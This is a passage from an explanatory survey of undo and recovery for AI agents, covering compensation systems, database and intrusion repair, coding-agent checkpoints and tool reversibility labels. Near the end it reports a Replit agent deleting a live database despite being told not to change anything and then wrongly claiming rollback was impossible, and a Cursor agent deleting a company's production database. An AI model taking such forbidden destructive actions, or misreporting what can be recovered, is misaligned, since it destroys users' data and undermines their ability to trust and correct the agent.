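Many developers instruct the agent to clean up after itself if something goes wrong. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unreliable. The result depends on how well the model reasons and on the examples in its prompt, and every failed attempt adds to the context and makes a mistake more likely. They have similar doubts about SagaLLM, which relies on a model to write the workflow's code, choose the compensations and find their inputs. Writing the recovery code by hand is also impractical, because the programmer would have to anticipate every path the agent might take.

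RAC puts recovery in the software around the agent. It records each tool call in a log before running it and adds the result afterward. If a call fails, RAC responds in stages:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that does not work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If no alternative works, it reads the log and compensates for the completed calls in reverse order.
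4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

To cancel a flight, RAC needs "cancel flight" to be specified as the compensation for "book flight", with the confirmation number from the original booking as its input. The application's developer can supply this information, or the tool's developer can include it in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC gets it from a language model, as it did in most of the experiments. The model no longer has to start the cleanup itself, but it may still choose the wrong way to do it.

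Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, both with and without a prompt about recovery, first on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Successful runs include those in which the agent correctly hands the customer to a person. On airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% of the time, against 82% for the ordinary agent. On telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded 100% of the time and RAC 99%, but SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC also used more tokens on the telecom tasks, about 176,000 against 100,000.

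On five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions listed the possible failures, the ordinary agent and RAC both succeeded every time. The main difference was how much time and how many tokens SagaLLM used. On one problem it took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, compared with 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens for RAC and 17 seconds and 11,000 tokens for the ordinary agent.

RAC's advantage appeared when failures were unexpected. Perera and colleagues wrote three problems with such failures and ran each one three times, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of successful runs with each model, in that order.

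| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The last problem is the closest to a saga, since the agent has to cancel the first two bookings after the third fails. RAC did best with the weaker model, but it logged 15 compensations for a job that needs two. With GPT-5.4, no system succeeded. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucinations. On the second problem, switching to GPT-5.4 let the ordinary agent succeed without RAC. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the case for RAC may be weaker or stronger today.

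The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution because Perera and colleagues could not get the published code to work and had to repair it. In an extra run of the second problem without limits on tokens or planning, their version of SagaLLM went through 10 rounds of replanning, used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without solving the problem. The result may partly reflect the repairs, but it illustrates what can happen when each failed plan triggers another rollback.

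RAC rolls back everything in the log, rather than only the steps that depended on the failure, so if one log covered a whole session, a failed car rental could undo an unrelated task that went well. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because stopping with an error would block harmless operations, such as printing text to a screen. But the rule also treats sending an email as harmless if there is no tool to recall it. They suggest having the user or a language model decide such cases, but have not built this yet.

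### An error that crosses two finished sagas

All these methods start when something fails, but nothing failed in the shop with the misread euro prices. Suppose task A, which saved the note and updated the costs, and task D, which relied on the note to order stock, had each run as a saga. Every tool call worked, so both sagas would have completed without running any compensating actions.

A check on what the results meant could have caught the mistake. SagaLLM has an agent that compares results with a list of constraints, and RAC lets developers write prompts for finding errors in them. But someone would have had to think to check the currency. Otherwise, both sagas count as successful until a person notices the wrong costs the next day.

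That person can start the compensations by hand, but will need things that a completed saga does not normally provide. One is Cn, the compensation for the last step, which in task D cancels the stock order. Another is a record connecting the two sagas. RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, and SagaLLM's graph describes a single workflow, so both could easily lack the link from the note to the order.

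Without that link, the person may compensate only for task A and leave the order in place. Korth and colleagues deliberately designed compensation to leave dependents in place. That makes sense if T is undone for some reason other than an error, as when a trip falls through because no cars are available. It makes less sense if T was wrong, because its dependents may be wrong as a result.

With the link, the person can work backward across both sagas, first cancelling the order and then correcting the costs. But by then the supplier may have shipped the goods, and may charge a return fee or refuse to take them back.

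Correcting the costs also becomes harder with time. Just after task A, multiplying all 200 costs by 1.10 would have fixed them. But the colleague has since corrected five by hand, so the same compensation would now have to skip those five. Otherwise, it would raise a correct cost of $55 to $60.50.

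## Repairing an old mistake while keeping later work

Someone who finds a mistake days later, after every transaction and saga has finished, could restore an old backup, but this would lose all the work done since the backup was made. Researchers have built systems that keep more of that work. Some delete only what depended on the mistake, and others correct the mistake and run the later work again.

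### Tracing who read the bad data

Database researchers studied this problem in the context of attacks. An intruder runs a transaction that commits normally, and honest users' transactions then read what it wrote. In *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu set out to undo the malicious transaction and those that depended on it while keeping everything else.

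Starting from the malicious transaction, their method marks the same dependents that a cascading rollback would, except that here they have all committed already.

An honest mistake can spread the same way. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $10 more than it costs the shop, and sells a lamp and table as a set for the sum of their prices. The lamp costs the shop $55, so its price is $65, the table's is $100, and the set's is $165. Then five transactions run.

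| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 enters a wrong lamp cost | Nothing | Lamp cost: $55 to $50 | Undo |
| T2 reprices the lamp | Lamp cost ($50) | Lamp price: $65 to $60 | Undo |
| T3 puts the table on sale | Table price ($100) | Table price: $100 to $90 | Keep |
| T4 reprices the set | Lamp price ($60), table price ($90) | Set price: $165 to $150 | Undo |
| T5 records the sale of a chair | Chair stock (8) | Chair stock: 8 to 7 | Keep |

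T2 read the wrong cost. T4 didn't, but it used the lamp price that T2 had calculated from that cost. T3 and T5 used none of these values, so the database keeps both. It restores the lamp's cost to $55, its price to $65 and the set's price to $165.

The trace is correct, but the repair breaks the invariant that the set costs as much as the lamp and table together. The lamp is now $65 and the table $90, so the set should cost $155. T4 had carried both the lamp's error and the table's discount into the set's price, and deleting T4 removed both, so somebody has to run it again.

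The method also requires knowing what each transaction read, but database logs usually record only writes. Ammann and colleagues showed that an analyst can work out much of this from the code of programs written in advance. An agent that decides what to read as it goes has no such code to analyze.

Tracing reads could also delete the colleague's five corrections in the shop with the misread euro prices. The colleague looked at the wrong costs before replacing them, so if the database recorded the read and the correction as one transaction, it would mark the correction as dependent on the mistake. The dependency exists, because the colleague would not have changed those costs otherwise, but the corrected values are right.

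The traditional alternative is to restore a backup and rerun all the legitimate transactions. *Database Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, a 2021 paper, points out that the database is unavailable during this process and that much of the rerun work was never affected by the malicious transactions.

### Rewinding a mail server and replaying its users' requests

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, accepted the drawbacks of replaying everything. They built a tool for people who run mail servers, who might misconfigure a spam filter and lose mail for days before noticing.

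The tool works in three steps. Rewind restores the whole server, including its operating system, to an earlier snapshot. Repair lets the operator change anything, such as the filter's settings or the mail software itself. Replay then sends the repaired server all the requests that users made after the snapshot.

This works because the log holds what users asked for, rather than what the faulty server did. A program between the users and the server records each request before the server interprets it. If the bad filter threw away a message, the request to deliver it is still in the log, so the repaired server can deliver it. Copying the server's later files over the repair would bring the damage back.

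Replay can contradict what users have already seen. A corrected filter might remove a message that somebody read last week. For each request that showed a user something, the tool therefore stores the output, usually as a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the output on replay. It ignores new messages and changes in message order. If a message has disappeared or changed, the tool usually puts an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user had saved a message to a folder that no longer exists, the tool recreates that folder inside a "Lost&Found" folder.

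Actions a user took after reading a message are harder to handle. If someone read a garbled message and deleted it, and the repair restores the proper text, the tool has no way to tell whether they would have kept the proper version. Brown and Patterson chose a cautious rule, which they call squashing. The tool typically cancels the deletion, informs the user and lets them decide. It does this mainly for requests that destroy or overwrite something, so if the guess is wrong, the user has some tidying up to do but hasn't lost a message.

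The tool also will not deliver a message on replay if the server has already sent the sender a final failure notice, because the sender may have acted on it. To keep more failures repairable, the server delays that notice, typically by four hours, and immediately sends a temporary one saying that delivery has failed for now and that it will keep trying. An operator who fixes the settings within those hours can still get the message through.

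In a test with 10,000 simulated accounts, rewinding took almost 10 minutes. A faster method took 8 seconds, but the operator could not have undone the rewind afterward. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic at its daily peak, so half an hour of mail took roughly 23 minutes to replay. Replay time depends on how much all users have done since the snapshot, even if the mistake affected only one mailbox.

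### Retro: rerunning only what changed

Retro, a system from 2010, repairs a Linux computer after an intrusion without replaying everything. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe how it records which programs read and wrote which files, and takes regular snapshots of the files. An administrator first has to identify the action that let the attacker in. Retro then does the following:

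1. It replaces that action with a harmless one, such as writing nothing, and restores the files that the action changed.
2. It goes through the later actions that used those files, in their original order, and checks whether each would now receive different input.
3. It skips an action if its input is effectively the same. Otherwise, it runs the action again and checks whatever used the result.

In the main example, an attacker called Eve alters a script that users run to typeset documents, so that it also starts her own program. Retro restores the script and reruns each use of it. The restored script calls the legitimate typesetting programs exactly as before, so Retro does not need to rerun those. It no longer calls Eve's program, so Retro removes that program's effects and keeps the users' documents.

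Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. They recorded two real attacks on a computer left open as bait, designed two to be difficult, and took six from the tests of an earlier system called Taser. Retro repaired all ten while keeping the legitimate work. For the first four, the table gives the number of files, programs and program functions that Retro had to repair, and the number it would have repaired without checking for unchanged input.

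| Attack | Repaired | Repaired without the check | Times a person had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the administrator's password | 7 | 724 | 1 |
| Erased traces from system logs | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Added an account and altered a script (Eve) | 190 | 874 | 1 |
| Replaced the login program | 880 | 880 | 3 |

The check did not help in the last case because every later login had used the attacker's program. Half of each login exchange took place on a user's own computer, so Retro could not repeat the logins by itself and prompted the administrator to redo every session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system, where the administrator might inspect the files from those sessions instead.

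Most of the other decisions were small. In Eve's case and one of the Taser cases, a person only had to confirm that Retro could discard the attacker's login session. In another case, Retro could not repeat a web browser's exchanges with the internet, and the user chose to ignore them because the browser had saved nothing worth keeping. Kim and colleagues write in their summary that six of the ten cases needed no human input, but their results for individual cases show five.

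Retro's repair time depends mostly on how far the damage spread. It repaired one small attack in 0.3 seconds, and took 4.7 seconds when the same attack was in a log about 10,000 times as large. The drawback is that Retro must record constantly, which added 35% to 127% to running time on a single processor core and produced between 4 and 150 GB of logs a day. At the top rate, a 2 TB disk fills in about two weeks, after which Retro must delete the oldest logs and can no longer repair mistakes from the period they covered. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, 2012) describes a later prototype that extends the method to attacks that spread between machines.

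### False dependencies

The large difference in the first row of the table comes from false dependencies, which arise when an action reads a file containing bad data but does not use the bad part.

A Linux computer keeps its accounts in a password file, with one line for each user. If an attacker, Eve, adds a line for herself and Alice then logs in, Alice's login reads a file that Eve changed. A simple trace marks the login as dependent on the attack, along with every document Alice edits and every program that later reads one of those documents. But the login needed only Alice's line, which Eve never touched. The shared folder for temporary files causes even more of these false dependencies, because almost every program uses it.

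Taser followed links of this kind and, according to Kim and colleagues, wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files. Users could set it to ignore certain kinds of links, but then it missed parts of some attacks.

Retro deals with false dependencies by working with smaller pieces. For example, it treats each file name in a folder as a separate object. When the password file changes, Retro first reruns only the small function that looks up Alice's line. If the function returns the same line as before, Retro does not rerun the rest of the login. The undo unit then contains the actions that would have gone differently without the attack, not every action that opened an affected file.

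Even this test can include too much. Linux gives every new account a number, and the administrator created Alice's account after Eve's. Without Eve's account, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to rerun all of her work. The particular number doesn't matter, so Kim and colleagues made Retro try the original one first.

The shop's label repair, which opened the shared memory without using the note about prices, has a false dependency of the same kind.

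### Delete, replay or warn

The three systems handle the price of the lamp and table set differently. Tracing and deleting leaves it at $165 until someone reruns T4. With Brown and Patterson's method, the shop would correct T1 and replay all five transactions, which gives the right price of $155. Retro's method gives the same price but reruns only T2 and T4, because the inputs to T3 and T5 have not changed.

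Suppose a customer had already seen the set advertised at $150. None of the three can change that, so the only option left is to warn the customer. Brown and Patterson's tool leaves an explanation in the user's mailbox. Retro emails users a comparison of what their screen originally showed and what it would have shown without the attack.

Deletion loses the most work but needs the least information, only a record of which transactions read which data. Replay keeps more work, provided that the rerun does the same job as the original. It is reasonable to expect that of a program that adds $10 to a cost, but much less reasonable to expect it of a language model.

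### When the actor is a language model

When Retro reruns a program, any difference in the result should come from the repair. With a language model, the difference may be due to chance. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove random choice. One reason is that rounding varies slightly with the number of requests the provider processes together. After one step is redone, every later step may also turn out differently. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents, adds that the tools may return different data by then, and concludes that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the original run.

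Saving the model's answers, as Mraz and colleagues suggest, avoids some of this. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which stores each answer with a fingerprint of the complete request. A replay reuses a saved answer only if its request is identical; otherwise, the model has to answer again.

This brings back false dependencies. If the note about dollars was in the agent's context during the label repair, removing it changes the request, so the saved answer no longer applies. Retro could rerun the lookup of one line in a password file, but a model call has no such small part to rerun. The shop could have the agent redo the label and stop there if the new label matched the old one. It would have to compare the labels themselves, because the model's intermediate wording would probably differ.

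The usual way of recording an agent's reasoning makes the unit even larger. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a system for finding and repairing agents' errors, each reasoning step depends on the one before it, so changing a step means rerunning all the later ones. Under that rule, a mistake at the start of a session makes the whole session one undo unit.

Brown and Patterson's method also requires care in choosing what to replay. Their log recorded the wishes of users, who were not the source of the fault. In the shop, the user asked the agent to update the product costs, and the agent made 200 faulty database updates. Replaying those updates would enter the same wrong costs again. If the user's request is replayed instead, the agent can get the currency right but may make a new mistake. Saved tool results are of limited use in such a rerun because, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns, a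 fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions the second time.

Rewinding an agent without repairing anything often fails too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent this by letting an agent carry back notes on, for example, which assumptions turned out to be false.

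All of these repairs also depend on finding the action that caused the problem. In half of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault occurred within the first 18% of the run, and it typically became visible much later. Automatic methods have been poor at tracing such faults to their source. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% at identifying the responsible step on Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed agent runs.

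Finally, a rerun can repeat actions outside the system. The usual safeguard is a "key", an identifier that lets a service ignore a repeated request, but it is less reliable here. Wang and colleagues point out that a model rewrites its request each time, so a key calculated from the new wording may not match the original. The harness could supply a fixed key, but many services don't accept one. In the test environment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), eleven kinds of write were unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accepted a key.

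Asking the agent to check first whether the action has already happened can make things worse. In the same experiments, when a recent action did not yet show up in the check, agents trusted the result and were less likely to ask for help than agents with no way to check. If the supplier's website is slow to list new orders, an agent that reruns task D may look for the first stock order, find nothing and place a second one.

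## Restoring a saved state: coding-agent checkpoints and database backups

A language model may do the job differently when it runs again, so most agent products offer a simpler kind of undo. They save copies of some state while the agent works, and the user can restore one. As with any backup, restoring a copy undoes all later changes to the saved state and changes nothing else.

What the products save varies a good deal. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems and sorted them by recovery boundary, meaning the main state that a rollback restores. They found three kinds:

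- Framework state is the agent software's own record of its work, such as messages, intermediate results and pending steps. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves this.
- Workspace state is the set of files that the agent works on, usually a software project. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI save this, often along with the conversation.
- Operating-system or virtual-machine state is a whole computing environment, including the programs running in it. E2B, which provides isolated cloud computers for agents, saves both files and memory.

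Saving a whole environment takes more time and storage than saving a few files. Even so, E2B's snapshots cover only the cloud computer, so restoring one would not cancel an order that the agent had placed with a supplier.

### What four products save

The table compares three coding agents, including the one in the code editor Cursor, with LangGraph.

| Product | What a checkpoint holds | When the product saves it | What a restore misses |
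|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that its editing tools changed, and the conversation | Before each user prompt | Most changes by shell commands and subagents |
| Cursor | Files that the agent changed | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Edits by hand, some changes by subagents |
| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | Before each file edit by the agent | Anything outside the project |
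| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and the next steps | After each round of steps | Files, remote services, memory shared between threads |

Claude Code backs up a file before one of its editing tools changes it, so that a rewind can restore the earlier version. It does not make backups before running shell commands. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, a rewind can restore the file only if an editing tool had already changed it during the session. Anthropic also warns that a rewind usually misses edits by subagents, which are agents that the main one starts for part of a job, and recommends using Git to undo those.

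Claude Code's checkpoints normally don't capture other people's edits either, unless the session has edited the same file. A rewind returns that file to its earlier content, so a colleague's later changes can disappear along with the agent's.

Gemini CLI restores a larger unit than Claude Code does. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it copies the complete project into a hidden Git repository before the agent edits a file, and a restore reverts every file in the project. Suppose the agent edits a pricing script at 10:00 and a colleague edits the project's instructions at 10:30. Restoring the 10:00 checkpoint in Gemini CLI would revert both files, while Claude Code would revert only the script. But Gemini CLI's restore also undoes changes that later shell commands made to project files. The feature is off by default. After a restore, Gemini CLI again shows the tool call that the agent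 was about to make when the checkpoint was saved, and the user can run, change or ignore it.

Cursor tracks only its agent's changes and advises users to keep their permanent history in Git. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*, it makes a checkpoint at every prompt that leads the agent to change code. Its undo has sometimes reverted too much and sometimes too little. In *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user with several agents open reported that undoing one agent's changes also undid all the others'. A reply said the new version had probably broken something that used to work. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* confirms that a restore does not fully cover subagents' changes. According to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, agents that run in Cursor's cloud have no restore button because their changes happen on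 a remote machine.

LangGraph is a toolkit for developers rather than a finished coding agent. A developer describes the agent's work as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a model call or a tool call. LangGraph runs all the nodes that are due, possibly in parallel, and then saves a checkpoint. LangChain's *Checkpointers* calls each round a super-step.

LangGraph uses a smaller unit for crash recovery than for deliberate undo. If three nodes run in parallel in one "super-step" and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the other two and reruns only the failed node. But a user can go back only to a boundary between super-steps. Every later node then runs again, repeating its model calls and requests to outside services, and LangChain warns that the results may differ.

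A LangGraph developer also chooses when to save. The safest setting writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. The fastest writes only when the run ends, so a crash midway loses all of the run's progress. Each checkpoint belongs to one thread, usually one conversation. LangChain keeps memory shared across threads in a separate store. If the shop's agent had put its note about dollars there, restoring the thread would have left the note in place.

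### Restoring the conversation and the files to different points

In Claude Code, the user picks an earlier prompt and then chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both. After a failed attempt, the user may want to restore only the files, so that the agent still remembers what went wrong. If the code is fine but the discussion went off track, the user may prefer to restore only the conversation.

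Restoring only the files or only the conversation can leave the agent's context out of step with the files. Suppose the agent renames the function "price" to "shop_price" throughout a project. If the user restores only the files, they contain "price" again, but the conversation still describes the renaming, so the agent may write code that calls "shop_price", which no longer exists. If the user restores only the conversation, the files contain "shop_price" and the agent has no record of why. An agent that rereads the files before editing should notice either mismatch.

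Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, reduces this risk by also undoing the latest turn of the conversation when it restores a whole project. Its "undo" command rewinds only the conversation, but it can list the files that changed in the turns it removed. Anthropic's developer toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, leaves the conversation intact when it rewinds files, so the developer has to tell the agent about the rewind.

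Checkpoints also restrict the order in which users can undo changes. In an example from Anthropic, Claude restructures a file after the first prompt and adds tests after the second. Rewinding to the second prompt removes the tests and keeps the restructured file. As with database savepoints, the user cannot undo only the earlier change.

Checkpoint history is also limited. Claude Code keeps file copies for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. That is long enough for a mistake noticed the same afternoon, but not for one discovered at the end of the quarter.

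### When a perfect restore erases someone's work

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when somebody edits a file after the agent has. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

1. Whole-file restoration puts back the saved copy, whatever the file contains now.
2. Restoration only if unchanged puts back the copy if the file still matches what the agent wrote. Otherwise, it leaves the file for a person to deal with.
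3. A three-way merge compares the file from before the agent's edit, the file from just after it and the current file. It removes the agent's changes and keeps the later ones, unless both affect the same line, in which case it leaves the file alone.

They made 48 observations, trying each method in four situations with four versions of a text file that differed in characters and line endings. For each method and situation, all four versions produced the same result.

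| Situation | Whole file | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
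| No way to save a copy first | Agent may not edit | Agent may not edit | Agent may not edit |

For example, an agent might wrongly change the return period in a shop's terms from 30 days to 14, and a colleague might then add a paragraph about gift cards. Restoring the whole file corrects the return period but deletes the gift-card paragraph. The second method keeps the paragraph but leaves the error in place until someone fixes it. A merge corrects the return period and keeps the paragraph.

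However, a merge compares lines of text and ignores their meaning. If the colleague had written that gift cards follow "the 14-day rule above", the merge would keep that sentence and remove the rule it refers to.

Hermes uses a form of the second method, described in Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. Whenever the agent writes to a file, Hermes records a fingerprint of that file. On a restore, it skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint and lists the files it skipped. The user can override this and restore everything. Hermes also saves the current state first, so the user can reverse the restore. Its unit is still the whole file, so if a colleague fixes one typo in a file full of the agent's errors, Hermes keeps all the errors along with the fix.

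Waghmare and Sufi then tested six tools for Git and the small database program SQLite, in 16 situations with two sets of text each. In one test, the agent made a Git commit, and then another contributor made one. A common way to undo a commit is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back by one commit without changing the files on disk. Because the contributor's commit was the newest, the reset removed it from the history and left the agent's in place. A safer version first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest, and did nothing because it was not.

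The soft reset also didn't fully undo an agent's commit that completed a merge of two branches. It restored the files and the history, but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. If someone committed the same files again, Git would create an ordinary commit with no link to the second branch.

Another Git test involved the staging area, where programmers collect the changes for their next commit. A programmer may stage one version of a file and then keep editing it. If the agent clears the staging area and tries to undo this by staging the file again, Git stages the newer version instead of the one the programmer had staged.

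In one SQLite test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its starting state exactly, but the other person's row was lost. In another test, the agent changed one row and someone else changed a different one. The undo correctly restored the old value in the agent's row only, so the database still contained the other person's change and didn't match its starting state. A check that only compared the database with its starting state would therefore pass the first undo and fail the second.

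A better target is the state that would exist if only the agent's action were missing. Korth and colleagues judged compensation in much the same way. This target is clear for the two changed rows but not for the deleted table, because the new row cannot exist without the table. Someone has to decide whether to keep both or move the row elsewhere, so in a further test a guard left both in place.

SQLite's rollback command could not undo updates in these tests because each update had committed before the tool returned. Instead, the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. If someone had since changed the row, the undo left the newer value in place. Even the simplest undo could leave something behind. After an agent created a table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, an empty table that SQLite uses for the numbering remained.

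Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to expose problems, so the results do not show how often such problems occur. They also made every later edit before the undo started. Even a guarded restore might overwrite a colleague's work if the colleague saves a file between the check and the restore.

### Rating tools before the agent uses them

The experiments were part of a larger project to label tools by how well an agent can undo their effects. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for an exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of changes may meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

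They define five classes and have labeled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
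| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in the irreversible class. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, but that figure counts calls, while the registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it. The registry also labels a tool by its broadest effect, so a tool that can run any database command gets the class of the most damaging command. More specific rules can then lower the class for harmless uses.

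The labels have had little validation. AI helped draft and audit them, and then Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150. Sufi rated 148 of these, but 139 of those ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (about 51%) matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. This match rate is a poor estimate for the whole registry because the sample deliberately included every tool from the two smallest classes.

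Sufi's review disagreed with the registry most about the tools labeled restorable, where disagreement matters most for undo. Of those 31 tools, the review left only one in that class and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of their software, and all gave the expected class, but they derived the expected classes from the same rules that the software follows. The checks therefore show that the software applies the labels correctly, but they don't test whether the labels are right.

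One label per tool may also be too coarse. The registry gives the Git commit tool class R1, but the problem with merges contradicts that label. Closing a browser tab is another example. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An agent therefore cannot tell whether closing a tab is reversible unless it knows the browser and how the page stores its text.

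### The newest checkpoint and the newest usable one

A restore can succeed and still return to the wrong state. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent editing a document. At checkpoint A, the document has passed its checks and somebody has approved it. The agent then saves a trial edit as checkpoint B, but the edit fails a required check. When a tool call fails soon afterward, the agent has to recover. Restoring the newest checkpoint would bring back the failed edit in B, and starting over would discard the approved work in A, so the agent should return to A.

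Zhang and Liu put this more formally. Let *B<sub>t</sub>* be the set of states saved by the time of the failure, *t*. Then

- *s<sub>t</sub>* is the newest state in *B<sub>t</sub>*, and
- *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the newest state in *B<sub>t</sub>* that the evidence and the rules still support using after this failure.

In the example, *s<sub>t</sub>* is B and *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is A. If no saved state has enough support, *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is empty. *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* can change even if the files don't. If A's approval expires or someone finds an error in A, A is no longer eligible, although the system can still restore it exactly.

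The usual tests would miss a wrong choice of starting point. If the system restores B, comparing the files shows a perfect restore. If the agent then happens to repair the bad edit, the final document also passes its checks. Zhang and Liu therefore judge the choice of starting point separately from the accuracy of the restore and the quality of the final result.

Zhang and Liu also judge the starting point together with the next action. Checkpoint A may be a sound version of the document, but if the failed tool call might have sent a payment before failing, retrying it could send a second one. The system may then have to stop and ask a person. A system that always stopped would never make this mistake but would be useless, so they want tests to include cases in which the system must continue.

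Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this risk in *ACRFence*. Restored agents sent requests that differed from the originals, so outside services accepted them as new. As one precaution, Zhang and Liu's prototype keeps the record of past actions outside the state that a restore can change, so the record survives even when the agent loses its memory of those actions.

The same prototype shows how hard it is to keep *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* up to date. It decides whether a checkpoint is eligible when saving it and does not check again when a failure occurs. In the shop with the misread euro prices, such a system would have marked the state after task A as eligible, and every later checkpoint would have contained the same wrong costs. When someone found the mistake the next day, all of those checkpoints would have become unsuitable, leaving the state from before task A as the newest usable one.

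### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

The rollback recovered the deleted records, so the most dangerous part of the agent's mistake was its claim that they couldn't be recovered. If Lemkin had believed it, the records would have stayed lost even though a usable copy existed. An agent's description of its own undo tools is generated text and can be wrong, so someone should check it against the product's documentation or, better, by trying a restore on a copy.

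Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now lists connected databases among the data a checkpoint saves, but the user has to choose to restore the database along with the code. According to Replit, a rollback removes all changes made after the checkpoint, so restoring the database would also delete any customer orders placed since then. The user can move forward again to a later checkpoint, but that restores the whole later state, including the mistake.

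In April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor deleted the storage volume that held the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the company's newest remaining copy was three months old. Restoring it meant losing three months of bookings, which the company began to reconstruct from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the deleted data.

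PocketOS had backups, but a single command could delete them along with the database. A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Cursor's checkpoints could not have helped either, because they hold a project's files and the bookings were on Railway's servers.

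## Task-level transactions for tool calls: Atomix and Cordon

Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent. Atomix and Cordon, two research prototypes from 2026, use software between the agent and its tools to hold the email back until the rest of the work is ready to be finalized. Both treat a group of tool calls as a transaction, but they set the boundaries of the group differently.

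### Which calls belong together

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) defines the unit of undo as the smallest piece of an agent's intent whose effects must settle together to preserve one invariant. This is usually more than one tool call and less than a whole workflow, typically one phase in which the agent reads data, plans a change and makes it.

In their main example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The invariant might be that customers receive confirmations only for complete trips. If each call were its own unit, the hotel booking would become final before the agent knew whether it could get a flight. If the whole session were the unit, the email would have to wait for unrelated jobs to finish, and a failure in any of them could cancel the trip.

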